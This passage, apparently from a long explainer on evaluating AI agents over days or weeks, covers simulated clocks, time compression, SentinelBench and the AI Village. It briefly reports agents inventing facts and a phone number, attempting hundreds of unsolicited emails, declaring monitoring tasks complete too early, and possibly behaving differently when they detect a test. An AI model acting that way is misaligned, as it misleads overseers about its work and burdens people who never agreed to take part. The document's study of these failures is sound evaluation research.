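A crash during an idle wait probably destroys less work, since the agent has little in progress, but it can go unnoticed for longer. If staff look in once a day, an agent could be down for almost 24 hours and miss up to 288 five-minute checks. That would have done no harm in Apple's queue, but an agent watching for a network intruder would have failed the task. A small separate program that alerts staff when the agent misses two checks in a row would catch the problem within minutes. Kapoor and colleagues also recommend real-time monitoring, though mainly to catch unwanted actions such as the invented phone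 number.

Even infrequent crashes add up over a whole benchmark. The App Store run had one crash in ten days. At that rate, the imagined benchmark of 250 week-long runs (1,750 agent-days) would have about 175. One crash is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but even a tenth as many would mean 17 or 18 restarts. After each one, somebody would have to decide whether the run still counts.

### The AI Village

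The AI Village, which the organisation AI Digest started in April 2025, has kept agents running in the real world for much longer than CRUX has. Each agent has its own computer, and all of them share a group chat. They pursue open-ended goals, such as raising money for charity or building an audience on the newsletter platform Substack. According to Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, they can do anything a person with a computer can do, including sending emails and posting on social media.

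The Village is unusual even among long evaluations. Most of the ten that Kapoor and colleagues survey took a long time because they involved a lot of work, such as writing a compiler over two weeks. Only the Village and Project Vend, in which an agent ran an office shop, depended heavily on donors, readers or customers who responded in their own time.

The Village also limits the cost of waiting by switching its agents off between sessions. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how it grew from four agents running for two hours a day to 27 running for eight, with goals that last one to three weeks. On that schedule, each agent can run for at most 112 of the 336 hours in a two-week goal. Donors can reply overnight while the agents cost nothing, although an answer that arrives in the evening waits until the next session. Kapoor and colleagues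 put the Village's cost at about $50,000 a year. That is about $137 a day for the whole group, compared with about $100 a day for the single agent in Apple's queue.

Over successive goals, the Village's organisers have seen agents invent facts, get stuck in unproductive loops and struggle with ordinary screens and menus. They have also seen clear improvement, and models from late 2025 could keep a project going for several weeks. CRUX has had too few runs to show a trend like that. Real-time tests can also burden people who have not agreed to take part. In some Village experiments, the agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.

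The Village is an imprecise way to measure agents, though. Asterisk compares it to a field site rather than a controlled experiment. The agents talk to one another, so it is hard to credit a result to one model. The results also depend on outsiders. A May 2026 post on the AI Village blog is titled "More capable AI, less money raised" and subtitled "It helps if your donors are human". Scoring the agents by donations would make it look as if they had become worse.

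### What a single success proves

A single successful run is compatible with a wide range of success rates. An agent that succeeds only 5% of the time will pass its first attempt one time in 20, so at the usual 95% confidence level, the App Store result rules out only success rates below 5%. Even five successes in five runs would rule out only rates below about 55%.

Single runs are even worse for ranking models. Suppose one agent succeeds 80% of the time and another 60%. With one run each, the better agent scores higher 32% of the time, the worse one scores higher 12% of the time, and they tie the other 56%.

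Repeating the run later doesn't fully solve this, because conditions change between attempts. Apple's app reviews appeared to be getting slower in early 2026, possibly because people were using coding agents to produce more apps. A later agent might therefore take longer and cost more to run for reasons unrelated to its ability. It might also have an advantage, because the researchers published their logs, and an agent with internet access could read how the first agent did the task.

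Kapoor and colleagues accept these limits but reply that such runs show what is possible, not what is typical. This is convincing as a defense of the warning they wanted to give. They told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing it, because spammers might soon submit apps by the thousand. A spammer doesn't need a reliable agent. With a 5% success rate and $25 per submission, each published app would cost about $500 in model fees, plus whatever the spammer spent on checking. A 5% agent is much less useful to a company that needs one particular app in the store by a certain date, and the run is weak evidence about that company's chances. The researchers suggest that evaluators also report success rates over many attempts, or per dollar spent, where they can afford to. Evaluators should at least report how many attempts they made, since an agent with a 10% success rate has a 65%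 chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

A success shows that the agent can do the task, but one failed run may reflect a poor scaffold or bad luck. Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated one of their two research questions with a different model and scaffold. Most of the same weaknesses reappeared, which makes their negative result more believable. The result still applies only to the models they tested. They couldn't include Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

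## Skipping idle time with a simulated clock

An evaluator who doesn't need to involve Apple itself can skip the App Store agent's ten days in the queue by running the agent in a simulated environment whose clock jumps to the next event whenever the agent waits. The agent still works at its usual speed, so one pass over the imagined benchmark, where each run involves an hour of work, would take about an hour instead of seven days.

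### A week with three events

The technique is discrete-event simulation, which engineers used to study factories and telephone networks long before there were AI agents. It needs a clock, a queue of future events in order of time, and a rule for jumping. Each time the agent waits, the program repeats four steps:

1. Take the earliest event off the queue.
2. Set the clock to the time of that event.
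3. Carry out the event, for example by putting an email in the agent's inbox.
4. Wake the agent if the event comes with a notification, and otherwise return to the first step.

Suppose an agent submits an app to a simulated app store at 9:00 on a Monday. The evaluator has queued three events: a newsletter on Tuesday, a question from the reviewer on Thursday and a verdict the following Monday.

| Clock | Jump | Left in the queue | What the agent sees and does |
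|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 9:00 | None | Newsletter, question, verdict | Sees that the store has received the app, and waits |
| Tuesday 14:00 | 29 hours | Question, verdict | Gets the newsletter, ignores it and waits again |
| Thursday 10:00 | 44 hours | Verdict | Gets a request for a privacy policy, sends one at 10:06 and waits |
| Monday 9:00 | Almost 95 hours | Nothing | Learns that the store has approved the app |

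The evaluator waits only for the few minutes in which the agent is working. The test can still detect careless waiting, because instead of waiting for the next notification, the agent may set an alarm, which the program adds to the queue. For example, an agent that sets its alarm for Sunday doesn't see a question that arrived on Thursday until three days later.

The simulated clock can skip time only when the agent waits. An agent that checks the store's page every five minutes makes 2,016 checks in a week, and each check requires a call to the model. At ten seconds and 25 cents per check (the price of the cheaper checks in the App Store run), the simulated week would take 5.6 hours and cost about $500.

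Another flaw in this simple version is that the store approves the app even if the agent never answers the question, because the verdict is in the queue from the start.

### Meta's Agents Research Environments

Agents Research Environments (ARE), a platform from Meta, avoids that flaw by letting events depend on what the agent does. The agent has three tools for handling time, which let it read the clock, wait a set period or wait until the next notification. As Andrews, Benhalloum and colleagues explain in *ARE* (2025), the clock normally runs in real time. When the agent calls either wait tool, the simulation jumps from one queued event to the next, so scenarios lasting hours can run in minutes.

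An evaluator can schedule an event for a fixed time or for a set delay after another event, such as a reply one hour after the agent sends an email. Conditional events check at intervals whether something has happened. For example, a driver cancels a ride only if the agent has booked one. Validation events end the run as a failure if the agent misses a deadline. In the app example, the evaluator could schedule the approval for four days after the agent's answer, and a rejection for Sunday if the agent hasn't answered.

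The evaluator also chooses which events trigger a notification. Meta's benchmark for the platform, described in *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), has 1,120 scenarios on a simulated smartphone. By default, the agent is notified of new emails, messages and calendar changes, but not of new products in the shop. One example task is to buy red running shoes as soon as they become available in size 6 for under $100. An agent that waits for the next notification could miss the shoes, so it has to decide how often to check the shop. At the highest notification setting, the platform notifies the agent when the shoes become available, so the task no longer tests whether the agent checks for them on its own.

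ARE produces the same events whenever the starting state, the random seed and the agent's actions are the same, which makes a failure much easier to investigate than one in the real App Store. The model's responses can still vary, so Froger and colleagues ran each scenario three times.

### Whether thinking uses up time

In the app example, the agent's answer took six simulated minutes because it took six real ones. A different clock rule would have given a different figure. Most agent benchmarks pause the world while the agent thinks, as Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026) note in *CoworkerBench*. The bomb-defusing game in *GPTNT* (2026) can be played with or without this pause. By default, the bomb's timer keeps running while the models generate text, so long reasoning and wordy messages use up time. In the other mode, the game pauses during generation and the models have a limited number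 of steps instead. Both modes test whether the models reason correctly, but the default also tests whether they can do it quickly.

Barres and colleagues make time depend on the agent's actions. In their simulated workplace, each of the agent's turns takes 30 simulated seconds, whichever model it uses, so an eight-hour day allows 960 turns. They chose this rule so that a missed deadline would reflect poor judgement or a bad order of work rather than a slow model or a busy server. However, the rule barely penalises long deliberation. An agent can think about one email for ten minutes and lose only 30 simulated seconds, while an agent that takes many quick steps loses 30 seconds on each. Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, also advances time only when the agent acts.

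The simulated clock can also advance a day at a time. *ClawMark* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) starts the agent with one message per simulated workday and lets it work until it is done, up to a limit of two real hours. The 100 office tasks last 3.6 workdays on average. Claude Opus 4.6 got through all of them, about 360 simulated workdays, in 22.6 hours.

Between these days, the evaluators change files, emails and calendar entries. They announce some of the changes in the morning message and leave the agent to discover the others. Across seven models from 2026, agents failed 56.5% of the checks on unannounced changes, compared with 31.6% of all checks. On tasks lasting three days, six of the seven scored lower on the second day than on the first, with Opus 4.6 falling from 80.6 to 69.0 out of 100. Meng and colleagues attribute the drop to the first outside change. That is plausible, but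 the second day's checks are also different and may be harder.

Day-long turns can test whether an agent waits for evidence before deciding. In one insurance task, a claimant presses for approval on Thursday, but the technical report needed for the decision arrives on Friday. Kimi K2.5 approved the claim on Thursday. Across the benchmark, agents failed nine of 147 checks for premature decisions of this kind. The format can't test whether an agent would look for news at sensible times, because a message wakes it every morning.

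The rules can give very different results for the same behaviour. Suppose an agent takes six instantaneous actions and thinks for ten minutes before each.

| Clock rule | Simulated time used |
|---|---|
| Time moves while the agent thinks | 60 minutes |
| Time stops while the agent thinks | None |
| Each turn takes 30 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Each action takes 1 second | 6 seconds |
| Time advances in day-long turns | None until the next day |

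With a deadline half an hour away, this agent fails under the first rule and passes under all the others.

### Freezing the clock in Gaia2

Froger and colleagues measured how much this choice matters by running the same scenarios under two clock rules. Gaia2's Time category has 160 scenarios, each designed to take no more than five minutes. In one scenario, the agent asks colleagues who will order a cab, and orders one itself if nobody has replied after three minutes. The grader accepts a timed action from five seconds before the correct moment to 25 seconds after it.

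In the default mode, the time the model takes to generate its response counts as simulated time. In "instant" mode, each action takes one simulated second, however long the model needed. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting passed 0% of the scenarios in default mode and 34.4% in instant mode. Claude 4 Sonnet passed 8.1% and 26.7%, so it scored higher than GPT-5 only when generation time counted.

Slow-reasoning models gained the most because they often chose the right actions but took them too late. Suppose nobody replies about the cab, and a model needs 40 seconds per step. It resumes at the three-minute mark, spends 40 seconds checking for replies and another 40 ordering the cab. The order goes through 80 seconds after the correct moment, which is 55 seconds past the grader's deadline. In instant mode, the same two steps take two seconds. A model that needs five seconds per step would be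 on time in either mode, so freezing the clock wouldn't help it here.

GPT-5's scores at its three reasoning settings fit this explanation. As the setting increased from minimal to low to high, its score on Gaia2's Execution tasks, which involve long sequences of actions, rose from 31.9% to 52.7% to 69.2%, while its default score on the Time tasks fell from 5.2% to 2.3% to zero.

GPT-5 scored 0% at the speed at which OpenAI's servers ran it in 2025, and it could score higher on faster hardware. The 34.4% is an estimate of how often it would do the right things at the right times if speed were hardly a constraint. Slowness wasn't its only problem, since it still failed about two-thirds of the scenarios in that setting.

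The scaffold allowed only one tool call at a time, which may have caused part of the gap. Froger and colleagues tested this by letting agents make several calls at once. GPT-5 at its low setting finished the Time scenarios 207 seconds sooner on average, but its score fell from 2.3% to 1.0%. Sonnet's score rose only from 8.1% to 9.5%. The one-call limit therefore seems to explain little of the gap, although the researchers didn't report this test for GPT-5's high setting.

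The gap also doesn't show where the delay caused a failure. An agent may miss a change, act on outdated information, or make the right decision but deliver it too late. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) introduces ChronotopeGym, a test environment that distinguishes these failures by separately recording when the environment changed, when the agent could observe the change, when it committed to a decision, and when its action arrived. An evaluator could use these records to decide whether an agent needs a faster model or only needs to check the environment again before it acts.

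GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet are 2025 models, so the sizes of these gaps are out of date. Barres and colleagues tested 11 newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, but thinking used almost no simulated time in their tests. More reasoning helped there, with 30% fewer failures on checks that required an action. A company can't use that result to choose a reasoning setting for urgent work, where the extra thinking might make the agent late. In a 2026 conference talk on Gaia2, Froger and colleagues argued that agents should respond quickly to urgent or routine matters and reason at length only when there is time. An evaluator would have to run a current model in both modes to find out whether it does this.

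The effect should usually be much smaller when outcomes take a week. Two minutes of thought is 40% of a five-minute scenario but 0.02% of a week. Thinking time still matters if the agent must respond within minutes, for example to a network intruder, or if it is working for most of the available time. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues gave six days misjudged how long their work would take, and a clock that stopped while they were thinking would have hidden much of that weakness.

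### Outages, rate limits and time limits

If thinking uses up simulated time, the evaluator has to separate thinking time from delays unrelated to the model. The provider's server may break down, or it may temporarily refuse requests because the evaluator has sent too many (a rate limit). When Meta's researchers tried running Gaia2 in real time, frequent rate limits lowered the scores of commercial models. They left those results out because nobody could have reproduced them.

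Gaia2's default mode therefore stops the clock when it sends a request to the model. When the response arrives, the clock moves forward by the time the model took to generate it. If a request fails repeatedly for three minutes and then succeeds in 20 seconds, the clock advances by 20 seconds. This makes comparisons between models fair, but it overestimates how well an agent will perform for a company that depends on the same provider, because outages will delay that agent.

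Limits on the length of a run raise the same problem. *Setting Limits*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes two such limits in Inspect, the institute's software for running evaluations. The time limit applies to wall-clock time. The working limit excludes time spent waiting for a free connection to the model, retrying failed requests or waiting for a person to approve an action. A run that reaches either limit ends early and nearly always counts as a failure, so with only a time limit, an agent could fail because the model provider's service was slow or unreliable.

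However, the working limit still includes some waits. Inspect normally counts time spent on commands and tool calls as work, even for a command that only sleeps for an hour. On a task with a seven-day wait and a four-hour working limit, an agent that waited by sleeping would run out of time after four hours. To prevent this, the evaluator can write a wait tool that uses Inspect's `suspend_working_limit()` function, which marks a period as waiting.

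Inspect can also undercount work, because it leaves out background programs that run during a wait. UK AISI therefore recommends always setting both limits. For the seven-day task, they might be four hours of working time and eight days in total, though neither limit would make the run shorter.

Even a time limit that looks generous can change the result. *ARE* reports that when Meta's researchers capped Gaia2 runs at 30 minutes, GPT-5 at its high setting lost about 10 points on Execution tasks and 20 on Search tasks. Evaluators should publish their time limits and the number of runs that reached them alongside the scores.

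### Faking the clock on a real computer

All the apps on Gaia2's simulated phone are part of the simulation and share its clock. But an agent that writes and runs programs usually needs a real computer, where many programs get the time independently.

*SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues at Apple, 2026) simulates the clock with libfaketime, a tool that intercepts a program's requests for the time and returns the simulated time. Scaffolds such as Claude Code can then run unmodified, and a job the agent schedules for the next morning starts when the simulated morning comes. The clock runs at normal speed while the agent or a background job is busy. It jumps ahead only when everything is idle, because a jump in the middle of a job could disrupt the job.

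Jung and colleagues tested their system by running 50 Gaia2 scenarios on three set-ups, including Gaia2's own software, for a total of 1,050 runs with Claude Haiku 4.5. Every scheduled event arrived on time. Runs on their system disagreed with runs on Gaia2's about as often as runs on the same system disagreed with each other. The jumps shortened the Time scenarios by a factor of at most 4.3, presumably because a five-minute scenario contains little idle time. The results suggest that the new clock works as well as the old one, but they are weaker evidence about week-long gaps, which these short scenarios don't contain.

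Jung and colleagues also used the system for a benchmark that simulates 30 workdays and can run in hours. The agent's session stops and restarts during the run, so what the agent knows the next day depends partly on its memory system. With Claude Code as the scaffold, turning on the built-in memory raised the scores of all ten models tested by 6 to 20 percentage points. The benchmark can therefore still measure how well agents carry information from one day to the next, even though it skips the nights.

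Libfaketime works on programs that load the system's shared libraries when they start, but programs with those libraries built in can still read the true time.

| Part of the computer | What can go wrong | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Security certificates | Websites prove their identity with certificates that expire. After a jump of several months, the computer may reject a real website's certificate | Keep connections to real services, including the model itself, on true time |
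| Login codes | Many two-factor codes change every 30 seconds, so a real service refuses a code generated at the wrong time | Use an imitation login service on the simulated clock |
| Scheduled jobs | An hourly backup has 168 start times in a week. After a jump, the computer may skip them all or run several at once | Put each start time in the queue, so that the clock stops there |
| Timeouts | A program that is waiting for a reply may behave as if a week has passed, and give up | Jump only when no request is in progress |
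| File dates | If some programs use true time, a new file can look older than the one it replaces, and software that processes only new files may ignore it | Use one clock for every program that shares the files |

Faults in a simulated clock can make a task harder or easier. An expired certificate can block an agent that would have succeeded in real time, while if a scheduled backup never runs, the agent never has to deal with a failed one. Evaluators can find many of these faults with little effort by running a fixed script through the simulated week before they test any agent. If the script can't log in or finds its files in the wrong order, the clock is causing the problem.

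Outside services cause the most trouble because they run on real time, whatever the agent's computer shows. An agent that writes to a real company on a simulated Thursday may get a reply dated the previous Monday, which could reveal that it is in a test. And if the evaluator skips the four days in which a real reviewer would have examined the app, there will be no verdict. The evaluator therefore has to imitate every person or service the agent waits for on the simulated clock, and decide how each one will respond and how long it will take.

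## Shortening the wait

A jumping clock removes the quiet stretches in which an agent has to keep watching. An evaluator who needs some of those stretches in the test can shorten the wait instead. Evaluators usually divide every delay by the same number, so a reply due in a week might arrive after ten minutes. An easier way is to change the environment between two messages and tell the agent that a week has passed.

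### What scaling leaves unscaled

A week has 10,080 minutes, so fitting it into a ten-minute test means compressing time by a factor of 1,008. The evaluator can divide customer and reviewer delays by 1,008, but the model still runs at its normal speed.

| | In a real week | In a week squeezed into ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| A model call of eight seconds | Takes eight seconds | Uses up the equivalent of 2.2 hours |
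| A one-day deadline | Leaves 24 hours | Leaves 86 seconds |
| A price dip of one hour | Lasts an hour | Lasts 3.6 seconds, less than one model call |
| An hour of work | Fills 0.6% of the week | Takes six times as long as the whole test |

The time an agent needs to do its work limits how far an evaluator can compress a task. Suppose an agent has a day to answer a customer and needs ten minutes to write the answer. If the evaluator compresses time by a factor of 144, the day lasts ten minutes, and at any higher factor the agent can't meet the deadline. The factor has to stay well below the time allowed divided by the time the agent needs.

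Compression makes agents look too slow when a task needs a quick response. In other ways it makes them look better than they are, because a short test gives them less opportunity to run up costs, lose track of earlier information or give up.

*The Agent Board* (2026), which describes a shared task board for agents, includes a simple model of how many turns an agent takes to wait for a result. An agent that polls checks once per fixed interval throughout the wait. An agent that sleeps until an event wakes it needs only two turns, one before the wait and one after. With checks every five minutes, the two agents take about the same number of turns in a ten-minute test. Over a real week, the polling agent makes 2,016 checks, while the other still needs two turns.

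Shortening the wait can also change the price of each check. Providers often charge less for text that they processed a few minutes earlier and still hold in a cache. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) quotes a scaffold's instructions on this point, which recommend covering an eight-minute job with two sleeps of about 270 seconds instead of eight sleeps of 60. Daily checks in a real week come long after such a cache has expired, but in the ten-minute version they are 86 seconds apart, so they get the discount.

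Each check also adds text to the agent's record. At eight seconds per check, a ten-minute test allows at most 75 checks, which may be too few for the scaffold to need to summarise or drop the early part of the task. The agent could also give up at any check. If it had a 1% chance of abandoning the task each time, it would have a 90% chance of still watching after ten checks and a 37% chance after 100. After a week of checking every five minutes, it would almost certainly have stopped.

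### SentinelBench

SentinelBench provides the most direct evidence on these effects because it has a speed setting. Maldaner and colleagues built 100 tasks on ten imitation websites, including an email client, a share-trading site and a music service. In 38 tasks the agent only has to notice an event and report it. In 42 it must also act, for example by opening each conversation to look for a file or applying for a job that requires a particular skill. In the other 20 the event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still watching at the end.

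The 20 tasks without an event prevent an easy form of cheating. In the ten-minute version, the event comes at a random moment between ten seconds and ten minutes. An agent that ignored the page and always reported success after nine and a half minutes would pass about 95% of the tasks that only require noticing an event, but it would fail all 20 without one. An agent that never reported anything would pass those 20 and fail the tasks that require noticing an event. A good score on the uneventful tasks therefore isn't evidence of patience by itself. GPT-4o, an older model, passed all 20 in one configuration but only 14% of the tasks that required an action.

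The researchers gave each agent one of two tools for waiting. The first lets the agent sleep for as many seconds as it chooses and then check again. With the second, the agent describes the event it is waiting for, and a program compares the page's text with an earlier copy once a second. The program calls the model only when new text appears and wakes the agent if the model judges that the event has happened.

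At the default length, GPT-5.4 did much better than the two weaker models. The researchers then ran it again with the script stretched to 40 minutes.

| GPT-5.4 | Sleeping, 10 min | Sleeping, 40 min | Event-driven, 10 min | Event-driven, 40 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 68% | 56% | 75% | 69% |
| Median cost per task | $1.17 | $4.65 | $0.23 | $0.48 |
| Median reaction time | 42 seconds | 39 seconds | 52 seconds | 55 seconds |

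When the task went from ten minutes to 40, the sleeping agent's cost rose fourfold, while the event-driven agent's only doubled. In the ten-minute runs, agents with the sleep tool often slept for only five or ten seconds at a time, or didn't sleep at all. At the sleeping agent's 40-minute rate, a week of watching would cost about $1,170, although an agent that knew it had a week might choose longer sleeps.

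Reaction times, measured on successful tasks, barely changed. If an evaluator treated the ten-minute script as a compressed week, the event-driven agent's 52 seconds would scale up to more than 14 hours. The 40-minute result suggests that the agent's real delay would stay near a minute.

On the tasks that required an action, however, GPT-5.4 did worse with the event-driven tool than with sleeping, passing 50% instead of 60%. The tool compares only the text of the current page, so it probably misses changes that the agent would have to click to see.

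### Agents that stop watching too early

GPT-5.4 passed 19 of the 20 uneventful tasks with event-driven waiting but only 14 with sleeping. In the logs, Maldaner and colleagues found that the sleeping agent sometimes stopped monitoring while acknowledging that nothing had happened. In one run, it reported that it had found no message in the chats in which a certain colleague mentioned the user, then submitted the form that declared the task complete. In the 40-minute version, most of the sleeping agent's failures came from stopping too early.

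The wording of the task may have contributed to the early stopping. The researchers added a line to every prompt telling the agent to submit the form once the conditions were met "and/or sufficient actions are taken", according to their blog post, *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents*. An agent could reasonably decide that one careful look was sufficient. But the event-driven agents got the same line and rarely stopped early, so the wording can't be the whole explanation.

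The difference between 14 and 19 passes is also uncertain, since chance alone would produce a split that uneven about one time in 11. If the difference is real, it could explain much of the drop at 40 minutes. An agent that has the same risk of quitting each minute and lasts ten minutes 70% of the time would last 40 minutes only 24% of the time (0.7⁴). It would pass about five uneventful tasks instead of 14, which would account for nine of the 12 tasks that the sleeping agent lost. Separate 40-minute scores for the uneventful tasks would show whether this happened.

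### How much the 40-minute test supports

For two independent sets of n tasks with pass rates p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the difference is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

With 100 tasks in each set, the standard error is 6.8 percentage points for the 12-point drop with sleeping and 6.3 for the six-point drop with event-driven waiting. The 95% intervals run from about −1 to 25 points and from −6 to 18, so the longer wait may have made no difference in either case. The evidence that event-driven waiting protects an agent from the effects of a longer wait is weaker still, because the two drops differ by six points with a standard error of 9.3.

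A task-by-task comparison could be more precise, since both versions contain the same 100 tasks. If 12 tasks changed from pass to fail and none changed the other way, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 2,000. If 30 changed from pass to fail and 18 changed the other way, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in nine. The overall pass rate falls by 12 percentage points in both cases.

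SentinelBench gives agents 30 seconds of grace at the end of a task, whatever its length, which slightly favours the longer version. An agent that takes 50 seconds to react will miss any event in the last 20 seconds of the script. About 3% of events fall in those 20 seconds in the ten-minute version, compared with under 1% in the 40-minute version, so the measured drop may be a little too small.

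The larger problem is extrapolating from 40 minutes to a week. Going from ten minutes to 40 is two doublings, and reaching a week takes about eight more. An agent's risk of quitting might fall once it has settled into a routine, or rise as its record fills with fruitless checks, and measurements at only two lengths can't show which.

*Tell me when*, Microsoft Research's October 2025 preview of the benchmark, covered longer waits. Agents had high success rates when the wait was 30 seconds or one minute, but succeeded only 5.6% of the time at one hour and at two hours. The researchers then added SentinelStep, which adjusts the interval between checks and restores the agent's saved state at each check so that its context doesn't overflow. Success rose to 33.3% at one hour and 38.9% at two hours. The percentages fit one, six and seven successes in 18 runs, so the sample was probably small. Still,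 a test with one-minute waits would have missed how often those agents failed when the wait was an hour.

Other problems appear only over simulated weeks. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways for agents to schedule their own work: sleeping, writing a small program that watches for events, and setting up scheduled jobs. One agent with the sleep tool delivered its daily summaries for a week, then slept for three weeks and tried to deliver the rest on the last day. On a task that involved predicting which Reddit posts would become popular, agents often chose a sleep interval at the start and kept it throughout. One run with 12-hour sleeps scored 5.5 out of 100, while runs of the same model with six-hour sleeps scored 38.

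Jin and colleagues also found that no method of waking was best for every task. Scheduled jobs and watching programs beat sleeping by about five points when GPT models had to spot breaking news. On a forecasting task, scheduled jobs did worse than sleeping, because agents woke so often that they kept revising their forecasts and became overconfident. An evaluator therefore can't assume that SentinelBench's preferred tool will be best for a week-long task.

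### When the agent knows how long things should take

SentinelBench's event times are artificial. Maldaner and colleagues placed the main events at random within the ten-minute window, and a language model chose the timing of the others. They warn that artificial times would interfere with an agent that anticipated how often different parts of a page change, and suggest that future versions take their timings from real online systems.

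Records of real use could help evaluators choose realistic waits. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) analysed 35,037 sessions of coding agents and found that the median session ran the model or a tool for only 20% of its lifetime. Most of the pauses lasted between one and ten minutes, and some lasted overnight. A ten-minute script may therefore be a fair imitation of many waits in coding, though a poor one of app review.

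Compressing realistic timings makes them unrealistic again. Recruiters post most jobs during working hours, but a compressed week has no proper nights, so an agent that uses its knowledge of offices and weekends to check less often gets no credit for it. A page that calculates ages from the computer's clock will also label a post from three and a half simulated days ago as five minutes old.

Agents do have some of this knowledge, and they can acquire more. She, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Wait*, tested four models on a simulated computer cluster, where three kinds of operation took 35, 45 and 55 seconds on average. The agent chose how long to sleep before checking whether the operation had finished. After each of 12 rounds, it learned how many checks it had made and how much time had passed. The score was

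checks × e^((confirmation time − true time) / true time)

so one check at exactly the right moment scores 1, and higher scores are worse. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with long sleeps and shortened them as they gained experience. The prompt recommended that strategy, so the models didn't discover it unaided. GPT-5.1 chose nearly the right times from the start.

Scaling down delays would penalise GPT-5.1 for correctly estimating how long they normally take. Suppose an agent expects a restart to take about 45 seconds, so it sleeps for 50 and checks once. If the restart does take 45 seconds, the agent scores 1.1. If the evaluator has divided every delay by ten, the restart takes 4.5 seconds and the same decision gets a much worse score of more than 20,000.

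Qwen3-next slept for 60 seconds every time, which happened to cover nearly all the operations, so it scored well without learning anything about them. An evaluator can detect a fixed wait like this by varying the delays between runs. To avoid penalising an agent for knowing how long operations normally take, the evaluator can tell it the compression factor or give it a few practice rounds, but the test then partly measures how well the agent adjusts to compressed time.

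One study counted the model's thinking time as part of the wait. Sometimes a model issued the sleep command at once, and sometimes it reasoned for so long that the operation finished before the model began to sleep. If the wait is compressed further, the operation will usually finish during the reasoning, and how long the model chooses to sleep will no longer matter.

### Telling the agent that time has passed

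An announced jump eliminates the wait. The evaluator sends a message such as "It is now Thursday, a week later", updates the files and inbox, and lets the agent continue. The day-by-day office tasks in *ClawMark* work roughly like this.

Liu and Gabriel (2026) used a simulated week in *PM-Bench* to test prospective memory, which means remembering to do something at a later time or when a certain event happens. Agents receive text describing the week and carry on with one activity while deciding whether any postponed task is due. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the week has 80 decision steps, or about one for every two simulated hours. GPT-5.4 did best of the eight models, with an F1 score of 65.1%. F1 penalises both missed tasks and wrong actions. The test measures whether an agent remembers its postponed tasks at each step, but the agent doesn't have to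 choose when to wake up.

The method works only if the announcement affects the agent as a real week would. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models infer elapsed time from the amount of text, and that they can learn about time between messages only from the next message. A silent week adds no text, so the model can't distinguish it from a silent second unless something in the context mentions it.

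To test which clues models rely on, the researchers showed them pairs of conversations and asked which response had taken longer to generate. In the hardest version, the timestamps pointed to one answer and the amount of text to the other. The two reasoning models followed the timestamps at least 94% of the time. Large models without special training in reasoning did so 40% to 49% of the time, and small ones 13% to 16%. Telling a weaker model that a week has passed might therefore have little effect if everything else in its context looks recent.

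Even a model that reads the date correctly may not act on it. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) varies the time between an agent looking something up and the user's next question. People judged whether the agent should look again or answer from what it had. For example, a share price goes out of date within minutes, while a published regulation usually doesn't. The paper tests 18 models on the 3,016 cases where people had a clear preference.

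On a scale where guessing scores 50%, no model got much above 55% without timestamps or above 65% with them. Timestamps mostly made the models look things up more often, including when they didn't need to. Stating the length of the gap outright, as an announced jump does, brought little improvement. A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time didn't help much either.

Models also looked things up more in longer conversations, with or without timestamps. Cheng and colleagues suspect that models use the number of turns as a rough measure of how old their information is. If so, they will treat information as fresher after a week with one message than after a week with 50. Detailed rules with examples reduced this weakness in some reasoning models, and training smaller models on similar cases reduced it a great deal.

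Studies have also found that agents misjudge how long their own work takes. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, gave models no timing information and found that GPT-5's median estimate for a task was six times the true duration. In a test with tools, GPT-4o's estimate was 30 seconds for tasks that had run for ten minutes.

Newer agents judge time much better when they can consult a clock. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to work on 222 tasks for set periods, from about a minute to 60 hours. GPT-6 Astra typically missed the requested time by a factor of 1.2, and Fable 5.1 by a factor of 2.9. On 23 of the tasks, they also asked agents afterwards how long an ordinary run had taken. With the original record in view, GPT-5.6 Sol was typically off by a factor of 1.07. When they removed timestamps and other clues, its error grew to a factor of 5.4,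 and the other two agents were off by a factor of about 2.6.

Current agents work out how much time has passed largely from the dates and times they read. An evaluator who announces a new date also has to change the file dates, log entries and system clock, or an agent that tracks time well will see that only four seconds have passed.

### What an announcement gives away

An announced jump tells the agent how much time has passed. That is harmless if the scaffold in real use puts the date on every message, since the agent would know anyway. Otherwise, the announcement gives the agent a fact it would have had to look up, and the test will overstate its ability.

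An evaluator can measure this help by running the task with and without it. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) does this for negotiations between models. Agents told the total time at the start do better when they also see the remaining time at every turn. A further condition repeats the original total at every turn, but not the time left, to test whether constant reminders of the deadline explain the improvement. An evaluator could similarly compare a message stating that a week has passed with one that gives only a new date and one that gives no date.

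The timing of the announcement is a bigger clue, as it is when a clock jumps to the next event. If something has changed every time the agent sees a new date, it soon learns that a new date means there is work to do.

The announcement may also reveal to the agent that it is being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 recognised handcrafted evaluations much more readily than realistic simulations of its normal use. A message that moves the date forward by a week mid-conversation could also make an agent suspect a test, and it might then check its work more carefully than usual.

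Evaluators can reduce these clues by putting the date where the real scaffold would put it and by including jumps in time after which nothing has changed, for the same reason that SentinelBench includes tasks in which no event occurs. If there are ten new dates and only three bring relevant news, an agent that treats every new date as a signal to act will be wrong seven times.

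## Building a simulated world with delayed consequences

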